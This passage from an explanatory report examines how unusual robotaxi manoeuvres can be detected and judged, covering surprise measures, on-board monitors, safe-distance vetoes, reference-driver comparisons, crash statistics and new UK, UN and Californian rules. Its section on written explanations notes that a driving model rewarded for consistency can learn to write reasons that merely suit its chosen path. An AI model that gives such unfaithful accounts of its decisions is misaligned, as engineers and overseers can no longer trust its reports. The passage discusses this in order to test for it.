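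*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists nine measures in three groups. Four concern motion: speed, acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration. Three concern other road users: collisions, the distance to the nearest object and the time to collision. The last two are leaving the road and the distance to its edge. A weighted average combines them into a score between 0 and 1. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that collisions count for more than the distance to other objects because they are failures of safety. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the organizers added red-light violations only in 2025, so earlier scores did not directly measure a habit like the Tartu policy's.

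Simulated traffic in which everyone keeps the same speed and direction scores 0.3985 on the 2025 version of the benchmark, and *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 0.7145 for its model. Differences of a few hundredths between good entries can therefore be meaningful. Scores from different years are not strictly comparable, because the organizers change the measures and weights every year.

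A policy can also match human driving more closely without driving better. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which noise in the data makes the recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road. A policy that stays on the road in every simulation scores worse there than one that sometimes leaves it. The paper's manual review found such cases in about 6 per cent of scenes. In Cornelisse and colleagues' comparison, the imitation model scored higher on realism than self-play with 30 minutes of human data (0.755 against 0.725) but caused more than twice as many at-fault collisions with replayed drivers.

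An average over thousands of scenes is also a poor way to detect one rare manoeuvre. A car that drove like a person but stopped dead once a month would score almost perfectly.

### Measuring surprise on the road

A car in live traffic has no recorded human to match. An observer's forecast can take the recording's place. The observer is usually a prediction model that gives a probability to each thing the car might do next. The surprise of a manoeuvre *m*, also called surprisal, is:

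$$S(m)=-\log_2 P(m)$$

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. If the observer gives a car on a clear road a 0.97 probability of keeping to its lane and a 0.001 probability of stopping dead, keeping to the lane scores about 0.04 bits and stopping dead scores about 10.

In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), Waymo researchers Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström applied this idea to traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. They used a neural network trained on real driving to predict where each vehicle would be, then compared the vehicle's actual position with the prediction made a second earlier. They did this separately for sideways and lengthways movement, so a sudden cut-in and a sudden stop show up as peaks on different curves.

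Plain surprisal turned out to be awkward. If 20 positions are equally likely, each scores 4.3 bits, though none of them should surprise anyone. The score also depends on how finely the software divides the road. With sections of 50 cm instead of a metre, each section has about half the probability, and every observation scores an extra bit. The researchers' alternative, Residual Information, compares what happened with the most likely outcome:

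$$R(m)=\log_2\frac{\max_{m'}P(m')}{P(m)}$$

The most likely outcome now scores zero, and the size of the sections cancels out. In the example, lane-keeping scores 0 bits and the dead stop scores 9.9 bits.

#### A shift in belief

These measures can react late. When a car that ought to yield starts to accelerate, it is still close to its predicted position, but the observer's forecast for the next few seconds has already changed. Bayesian surprise measures that change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that pulls a policy towards a human anchor, here comparing the new forecast with the old one. If the observer's confidence that the car will yield falls from 0.9 to 0.1, this gives:

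$$0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.9}+0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 2.5\text{ bits}$$

Bayesian surprise can be high even when nothing unusual happens, because any useful information changes a forecast. For example, an observer sees a car on a motorway with its indicator on and thinks it equally likely that the driver will change lanes or has forgotten to switch it off. When the car stays in its lane and the probability of that outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.99, Bayesian surprise is 0.9 bits, although both outcomes were ordinary. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore devised Antithesis, a measure that counts only outcomes that were less expected than average and have become more likely. It is 0 for the car with its indicator on and about 2.9 bits for the car that fails to yield.

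The researchers tried the four measures on two events, a car that suddenly cut in and one that stopped abruptly in the middle of a right turn. Antithesis stayed at zero more of the time than Bayesian surprise, as intended. Comparing the latest forecast with an older one produced higher and earlier peaks. But the researchers picked both events for being surprising, so the test can't show how often the measures would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic.

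In both events the surprising vehicle belonged to someone else, but the researchers suggest that companies could use the same measures on their own cars, during development or on board. The monitoring software would have to forecast the robotaxi's movements without access to its planned path, because software that had the plan would register none of the car's manoeuvres as surprising. It would also have to ignore irrelevant surprises, such as an unexpected stop on a parallel road.

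Whether a manoeuvre counts as unexpected depends on what the observer is used to. Marc Schreiber was surprised at his crosswalk by Waymos' newer, bolder driving. A model trained when the cars were timid would also flag that driving as unexpected, until it was retrained on recent traffic.

#### How surprise delays other drivers

Surprise also affects how soon the driver behind can react. Older models used a fixed response time, such as 1.25 seconds for brake lights. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) instead measure response time from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. Brake lights on an open freeway count as such evidence, but those in front of a red signal don't, because drivers expect them there.

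They studied 36 crashes and near-crashes from a large American project that had filmed volunteers' everyday driving. In each, a driver was closing in on a vehicle ahead. For every event, two people marked the first surprising evidence and the moment when the vehicle ahead was visibly growing fast enough to leave no doubt. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. The best-fitting line was:

$$\text{response time}=0.63+0.47\times\text{ramp-up time}$$

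If the evidence that a robotaxi is stopping takes one second to build up, the driver behind starts to respond after about 1.1 seconds and, at 50 km/h, has covered 15 metres by then.

The team then predicted the average response times in four earlier simulator experiments in which the vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly.

| Gap to the vehicle ahead | Its braking | Ramp-up time | Observed response | Predicted response |
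|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 0.60 g | 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.35 g | 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.51 g | 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 2.5 s | 0.55 g | 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

The model explained 62 per cent of the variation between the four averages, whereas a fixed 1.25 seconds would have been far too short for three of them. The model describes only attentive drivers, because the team left out people who were drowsy or looking away. The team also left out five events in which the driver never responded.

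Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, simulate a driver's whole reaction to an unexpected manoeuvre. The simulated driver keeps to a plan until accumulated surprise reaches a threshold, then chooses a new one. It normally assumes that others obey the rules, because a driver who took every possible swerve seriously would often brake needlessly. Once another vehicle breaks a rule, the simulated driver stops assuming that the vehicle will follow that rule. The researchers adjusted the model to match human data on a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses the centre line. They then tested it, with the same settings, on a car that fails to yield at a junction. Waymo (2026) uses the model as a reference driver.

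This suggests that one strange manoeuvre by a robotaxi can change how people respond to its next few seconds of driving, even if that driving is normal.

### Monitors for unfamiliar scenes

Surprise measures are based on what a car does. An on-board monitor can instead check whether the scene resembles anything the policy was trained on and, if it doesn't, raise an alarm before the car does something odd.

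A common monitor compares several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree in familiar scenes. If five networks all plan a speed of about 30 km/h two seconds ahead, the monitor raises no alarm. If their planned speeds range from 0 to 35 km/h, the scene is probably unlike the training data, and the car can slow down or ask a remote worker for advice. But because the networks share their data, they can all learn the same shortcut, such as taking a stopped car as a sign to stay stopped, and agree on the wrong plan.

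Another approach flags road users whose movements differ from a prediction. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) reports that a vehicle's largest deviation was a better warning sign than its average one, because many risky events are brief, and half a second of violent swerving barely changes a ten-second average. The evaluation analysed one set of traffic recordings after the event, so it doesn't show that the method would be fast or reliable enough in a moving car.

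Even a perfect monitor helps only if its alarm leads to the right response. The Waymo on the flooded road detected the water but drove into it, and the one at the Austin school bus requested help but received a wrong answer.

### Hard braking and outside reports

Once a fleet is on the road, the simplest signal is hard braking, which every car can record. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues cite two studies that give this some support. In one, sudden evasive action identified conflicts with pedestrians better than the time to collision did, and the other linked jerky driving to a higher risk of crashing. But a car can smoothly run a red light at an empty junction without braking hard. It can also force somebody else to brake without braking hard itself, so the company also has to search its sensor data for other people's reactions.

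Riders notice behaviour that no threshold covers. Mike Johns's Waymo circled a car park at low speed, without a collision or an emergency stop, and each turn may have looked normal by itself. But riders also complain about good decisions, and they seldom see a close pass as the cyclist does.

Police and school reports are useful because they are independent of the company. The Austin school district could count violations because its buses carry cameras, but few other kinds of odd driving are recorded this way. None of these reports, including the school district's, shows how often the cars behaved correctly, so an analyst can't use them to calculate a rate.

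### Explanations in words

Some newer driving models output a written reason for each decision, which could make faults easier to spot. If a car brakes on an empty road and its log lists a pedestrian as the reason, an engineer can start by checking for a false detection. This only works if the stated reason is what actually caused the action.

The simplest test reduces the planned path to a few basic actions, such as braking or steering left, and checks them against the model's written reasoning. A plan to accelerate fails if the reasoning describes stopping for a cyclist. NVIDIA reported in its 2025 Alpamayo-R1 paper that further training with reinforcement learning improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37 per cent. This is a relative gain, so it doesn't show how often the two still disagreed.

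Agreement between the text and the path is also weak evidence that the stated reason produced the action. A model rewarded for consistency can learn to write text that suits the path it would have chosen anyway. A stricter test would change the scene. If the stated reason for braking is a pedestrian, engineers can remove the pedestrian from the images and run the model again. If the car still brakes just as hard, it was responding to something else. Driving scores such as AlpaSim's, which Da Col and colleagues used in 2026, can't replace this test, because a false explanation doesn't lower the score. The stated reason is more open to question in Tesla's system, where explanations are only auxiliary outputs, according to Elluswamy.

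### Why most alarms are false

All these detectors have to find something rare. If *r* is the number of faults per mile, *d* the share of them that a detector catches and *f* its number of false alarms per mile, the share of alarms that are real is:

$$\frac{d\,r}{d\,r+f}$$

If a crash detector's false-alarm rate stays the same, a smaller share of its alarms will be real on a safer car. Suppose a detector catches every impending crash and gives one false alarm per 10,000 miles, or 100 per million. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, Autoware crashed about 3,010 times per million miles, so 97 per cent of the detector's alarms would be real. On a car that crashes as often as a Michigan driver, 3 times per million miles, only 3 per cent would be real. For at least half to be real on that car, the detector could give no more than three false alarms per million miles.

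How much false alarms matter depends on what each alarm triggers. At the human crash rate, a fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in autumn 2025, would produce about 206 alarms a week, six of them real. If a person reviews each recording for ten minutes, that is 34 hours of work a week, which one full-time employee could do. If each alarm instead makes the car brake hard, the fleet would make about 200 needless emergency stops a week, some of which could cause crashes.

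Surprise thresholds have the same problem. If the observer's forecasts are accurate, an event with a probability of 0.001, or about ten bits of surprise, should still happen about once in 1,000 opportunities. With one such opportunity every ten seconds, a car that drives normally would set off a ten-bit alarm about every three hours. At an average of 20 mph, the same fleet would set off about 36,000 alarms a week.

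A second check can remove many false alarms. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest requiring both surprise and closeness, since a cyclist who deliberately cuts close behind a moving car is near it but not behaving surprisingly. If a second check keeps 90 per cent of the real alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones, the 3 real and 100 false alarms per million miles fall to 2.7 and 5, so about a third of the remaining alarms are real. The gain is smaller if both checks fail for the same reason, such as a sensor fault that makes a parked car appear to jump into the road.

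Each added check also discards some real faults, and harmful habits common among human drivers may never be flagged for checking. If most local drivers roll through a particular stop sign, an observer trained on their driving is unlikely to flag a self-driving car that does the same.

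## Judging whether an unusual manoeuvre is harmful

An unusual manoeuvre can be safer than an ordinary one. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that when a Waymo tried to get past the rolling police roadblock mentioned earlier, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, an officer swerved in front of it to force it to slow down. The police usually slow traffic like this because of a hazard further ahead that drivers can't see yet. Overtaking a slow car is far more common than swerving in front of one, but here overtaking was the dangerous manoeuvre.

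A passenger may not know why a car did something odd. Suppose a robotaxi passing the stopped delivery van brakes hard because its sensors detect a child the passenger can't see. Braking creates a 2 per cent chance that the driver behind hits the robotaxi, but driving on would have created a 20 per cent chance of hitting the child. If the software had mistaken a shadow for a child, the passenger would feel the same jolt, and braking would carry the same 2 per cent risk with no benefit. Whether the stop was harmful depends on what would have happened otherwise, which a surprise score doesn't measure.

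Video clips aren't conclusive evidence of whether an unusual manoeuvre is harmful either. Another driver filmed the Waymo on Interstate 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but a company that releases its own footage can publish the rescues and leave out the needless stops.

### A minimum safe distance

One way to judge a manoeuvre is to check whether it left enough room. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its five rules are based on the legal duty of care, which requires drivers to take reasonable care not to harm others: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far,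 and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

The rule against hitting someone from behind starts from a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect. The car behind needs a moment to respond, may even be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the car in front. The distance is safe if the two still don't touch. The minimum is the distance the rear car needs to stop minus the distance the front car needs:

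$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

Here *v*r and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*min, and the front car at no more than *b*max.

Suppose one car is following another, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), when the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4. It covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake and 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum safe distance between them is therefore about 40 metres, or roughly a two-second gap.

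That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car can also brake at 8 metres per second squared, 13 metres is enough. If the rear car must allow for the car in front stopping instantly, it needs 65 metres, and with gaps that long a busy road would carry far fewer cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed values, since those values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

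When the distance becomes too short, the rear car may not exceed the assumed acceleration during its response time. After that, it must brake at *b*min or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the distance is too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows these rules never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. The proof starts from a safe distance and shows that, if the distance becomes unsafe, following the rules prevents a collision until it is safe again. The same argument then applies to each later unsafe period.

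A similar formula covers cars heading towards each other. Suppose the self-driving car passes the delivery van at 5 metres per second in the oncoming lane, and another car approaches at 10 metres per second. Both must be able to stop in time, and the car on the wrong side has to brake harder. With braking rates of 4 metres per second squared for the self-driving car and 3 for the other, and the same response time and acceleration as before, they need at least 33 metres between them.

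#### A veto on board the car

The rule applies to any car, however its software works, so engineers can use it to check a learned policy while the car is driving. A separate program calculates the highest acceleration that the rule allows for each nearby vehicle, takes the lowest of these values, and replaces the policy's command if it exceeds that limit. In the example above, if the policy's command is to speed up gently 38 metres behind another car, the program makes the self-driving car brake instead. The program can calculate the limit for each vehicle separately because a command that meets the lowest limit meets them all.

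*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, cites work on an older design of this kind called the simplex architecture. In that design, a simple controller that engineers trust takes over from a complicated one that they can't fully check. Waymo's validation layer does a similar job.

A computer has checked part of the reasoning. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal proof, made with theorem-proving software, that cars obeying the rule along a lane don't collide. The project also derived monitors from the proof, which compare simulated cars with the mathematical model and report where they differ. This comparison matters because a proof about idealized cars may not hold for a real car with worn brakes.

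The veto can itself cause odd driving. In the example, it doesn't restrict the car at a gap of 41 metres, but at 40 metres it forces the car to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more. That is harder than any braking in Carlowitz and colleagues' test-track experiment. A policy that keeps a slightly longer gap would seldom trigger the veto.

A program that checks whether the car keeps a safe distance would not flag many of the harmful manoeuvres in earlier sections. A Waymo that drives between cones into an empty closed lane may have plenty of room in front of it. A car that brakes for no reason also passes the check, because the driver behind is responsible for keeping a safe distance. And if the perception software misses a lorry, or places it ten metres too far away, the program will approve a gap that is too short.

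### Comparison with a competent driver

A distance rule doesn't show whether a good driver would have done the same thing, so analysts also compare the car with a reference driver, which is a model of a competent human. They reconstruct a crash in simulation, replace one of the vehicles with the self-driving car, and see whether the collision still happens. Then they run the simulation again with the reference driver in place of the self-driving car.

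Waymo began with only the first half of this comparison. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues examined fatal crashes involving human drivers in an area where Waymo operates. In the simulations, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 per cent of the crashes and made another 10 per cent less severe, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles. It made no difference in the remaining 8 per cent, in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

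Some of the human drivers in those crashes may have been drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, so outperforming them doesn't show that a car drives well. Waymo therefore built a model called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. It uses the surprise-based response times described earlier to estimate when such a driver would respond, and it also estimates how they would try to avoid the collision. Waymo (2022) reported that in simulations of 16 conflicts, based on ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software prevented 12 collisions and the model prevented 10.

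The comparison is demanding because no real driver is attentive all the time. But the software's lead comes from two crashes out of 16, and small modelling choices could change it. At 50 km/h, a reference driver who responds 0.3 seconds later travels another four metres before braking, which may be enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

Waymo has an interest in the result. Its researchers designed the reference driver, selected the crashes and ran the company's private software in the simulations. Outsiders can't repeat the test, although they can read the method.

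A more serious problem for judging odd manoeuvres is that the NIEON model starts from the situation created by the self-driving car's earlier behaviour. The test therefore measures only how well the car and the model avoid a collision once a conflict has begun. If a robotaxi has driven into a closed lane, the model starts in that lane too, although a competent human would never have been there. The test also leaves out crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, so it can't detect the harm done by needless braking.

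Waymo's newer reference driver, ReD, introduced in June 2026, could fill part of this gap. It is the model by Schumann and colleagues described earlier. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, whereas ReD simulates the whole reaction and can also slow down early to avoid a conflict. It needs no human annotators, so it could run on thousands of scenes. Waymo has released the research code under a licence that allows academic benchmarking but not commercial use. Researchers can now look for flaws in the model, but they would still need data on how Waymo's cars drove to compare them with it.

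### Crash rates

Crash totals avoid these modelling problems because they count what happened on the road. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless fleet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82 per cent fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

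The published numbers imply that Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, even though the count is small. If Waymo's true rate produced nine such crashes on average, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing three or fewer.

Comparisons between the crash rates of self-driving cars and human drivers are easy to get wrong. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. A company counts its own crashed cars, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. The human benchmark also varies by location, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives. Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive.

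Waymo also raises the injury-crash rate it uses for human drivers, because official estimates suggest that 32 per cent of these crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for serious crashes.

Waymo's safety advantage has lasted as its fleet has grown. Over its first 56.7 million miles, the company found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer at intersections. The latest figures are 93 and 96 per cent.

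Fully independent analyses are harder to find. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, though Waymo took part in that work too. Outsiders can check the arithmetic because Waymo publishes its mileage, its list of crashes and the human benchmarks. Quartz also mentions analysts' objections that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

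Raw counts from regulators can't replace such comparisons. An analysis for the California State Assembly found that companies with self-driving cars had reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in 12 months. But companies must report even scratches. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 per cent of those Waymo has reported changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

#### Crashes from behind

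If self-driving cars often brake unexpectedly, we would expect other drivers to rear-end them. Waymo's breakdown of injury crashes gives some idea of whether this is happening.

| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
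| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected with human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's, partly because a car has little control over who hits it from behind. A distracted driver can run into a robotaxi that has been waiting at a red light for 20 seconds, and even the best driving policy would not prevent it.

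Needless braking may account for some of the rest, but the totals don't show how much because they include every front-to-rear crash, whoever was at fault. An analyst would need to know how many of the 88 happened while the Waymo was braking, how hard it braked, and whether anything was in its way. Waymo's cars still have about half as many of these crashes as human drivers, so unexpected braking has at most reduced their advantage.

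### Why good totals can't clear a rare manoeuvre

A fleet can have an excellent safety record even if its cars occasionally make a dangerous manoeuvre. Suppose a software update had introduced a rare swerve that caused three more serious crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Serious crashes would have doubled from three to six, but that would still be 90 per cent fewer than the 58 expected with human drivers.

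If a manoeuvre has never caused a crash, statistics can limit how dangerous it might be. Let *p* be the chance of a crash per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is about:

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

If events happen at a rate of *p* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. So if nothing has happened in *n* miles, analysts can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

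The upper limit on the crash rate is high for new software because it has driven few miles. Waymo's total rose from over 220 million miles in March to 271.3 million in June, or about 4 million a week. If the fleet drives a new release for four weeks, about 16 million miles, without a certain kind of crash, the rate of that crash could still be as high as one in every 5.3 million miles, or one every nine or ten days across the fleet.

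Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a similar argument against judging cars by mileage alone. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving. By the rule of three, a fleet averaging 30 mph would have to drive 90 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Showing that it was a thousand times safer, the level they think the public will demand, would take 90 billion miles, or more than 400 years at Waymo's recent pace. Even a small change to the planning software could introduce a new fault, in which case the count should start again.

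Simulated miles are quicker to collect, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that they can fill the gap. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator predicts the crash rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. They then train a new policy, which once in a hundred million times does something weird that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The old policy never did this, so nobody has checked how the simulated drivers respond to it, and the simulator could miss the danger completely.

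Miles are also the wrong unit for many odd manoeuvres. A car can't drive into a closed freeway lane unless it comes across one. If a fleet encounters 1,000 such closures and enters none of them, the true rate of entry could still be three in 1,000, however many millions of miles the cars drove. Those encounters may also provide less evidence than 1,000 independent ones, because cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place. When three Waymos entered the same closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026, they provided little more information than one car would have.

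### Harms that leave no crash

Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records don't include vehicles that weren't hit. Counting these crashes would unfairly make Waymo's cars look worse than human drivers who did the same thing. But an unusual manoeuvre can cause such a crash. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and a cyclist swerves round it into the path of a lorry, the comparison would omit the crash.

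Near misses don't appear either. Analysts could count how often a robotaxi makes somebody else brake hard, or passes a cyclist with less than a metre to spare, and do the same for human drivers on the same streets. These events are far more common than injuries, so counting them would reveal a change in driving style sooner. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that near misses may not predict the rare, difficult crashes, because they can have different causes.

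Fear is harder to count than injuries or collisions. After the Burlingame incident, a Waymo spokesperson stressed that nobody had been injured and no cars had collided. A ride like Elliot Slade's through the roadworks in May, when he feared for his life, could also end without an injury or collision. Fear does not prove that a manoeuvre was wrong, since a passenger may be just as frightened when a car brakes in time for a hidden child. But it still harms the passenger, and a company that measures only injuries has no reason to reduce it.

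A stationary car can do serious harm without hitting anyone. NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can't Run from the Law* (2026) reports that robotaxis in Northern California had stalled in busy intersections and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Paoletto reports that others stopped at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a police officer in Nashville had to move a Waymo that was blocking an intersection. A patient whose ambulance arrives two minutes late because of a stalled robotaxi may be worse off than someone in a minor collision, but crash statistics include only the collision.

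### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a competent human driver as their standard. This is stricter than using the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A fleet that crashes less often than the average driver may still not meet it.

#### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. British courts already apply this standard to people, as the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* explains. A driver who falls below it is guilty of careless driving, and a driver who falls far below it is guilty of dangerous driving. This applies even to a single reckless overtake by someone who has driven for 20 years without a crash.

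The government will apply the standard to self-driving cars through a statement of safety principles. The draft statement in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) is meant for deciding which cars may use public roads. According to the law firm CMS, it contains ten principles on matters such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and interacting with other road users. These principles could be grounds for objecting to a manoeuvre even if it injured nobody.

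The government also plans to use the principles to evaluate each fleet's performance every year, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). But the consultation closed only in September 2026, and ministers don't expect the full system to be ready until late 2027.

#### The UN rules

A United Nations forum approved international rules for automated driving in June 2026. A car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring it after it goes on sale (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The law firm Shoosmiths notes that this protection covers people inside the car as well as other road users. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a draft clause on unreasonable disruption to traffic, which could apply to a car that stands still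 at a green light.

The rules are not yet in force, although UN News expected them to take effect in about a month. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the rules will take effect after that period, around the end of January 2027.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules depend more on the manufacturer's own safety case and on monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. The rules also do not specify one model of the competent driver. Under proposed guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they define such a driver, and no one approach would be preferred.

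This flexibility helps because a fixed list of tests could miss a manoeuvre that nobody had thought of. But it also lets a company devise its own benchmarks, as Waymo has done with NIEON and ReD. How well the approach works will depend largely on whether the officials who assess a safety case have the expertise and data to challenge it.

#### California's notices and the freeway ban

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company behind it. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must send the notice on to the department within 72 hours. An officer who reasonably believes that the driving put others at risk of injury can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline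 to 24 hours. A company that fails to pass on a notice can lose its permit.

Companies must also answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, according to *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026). This rule addresses a harm that crash counts omit, but a quick answer helps only if the company can then move the car.

The notices create a record of bad driving that did not end in a crash. They can't show how often such driving happens, because officers see only a fraction of what a fleet does. The notices also cover only violations of traffic law, so they may miss a car that brakes for a shadow and may include one that crosses a solid line to give a cyclist more room.

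The DMV can also act before anyone is injured. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier fixes. Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports, and in past disputes has pointed to its 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes. The two positions are compatible because Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, so the 95 per cent figure is weak evidence of how its cars handle a closed freeway lane.

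To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter doesn't specify how reliable they must be. If the DMV wanted 95 per cent confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, the cars would have to encounter about 3,000 separate closures without entering any. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it can collect some of that evidence without putting passengers at risk.
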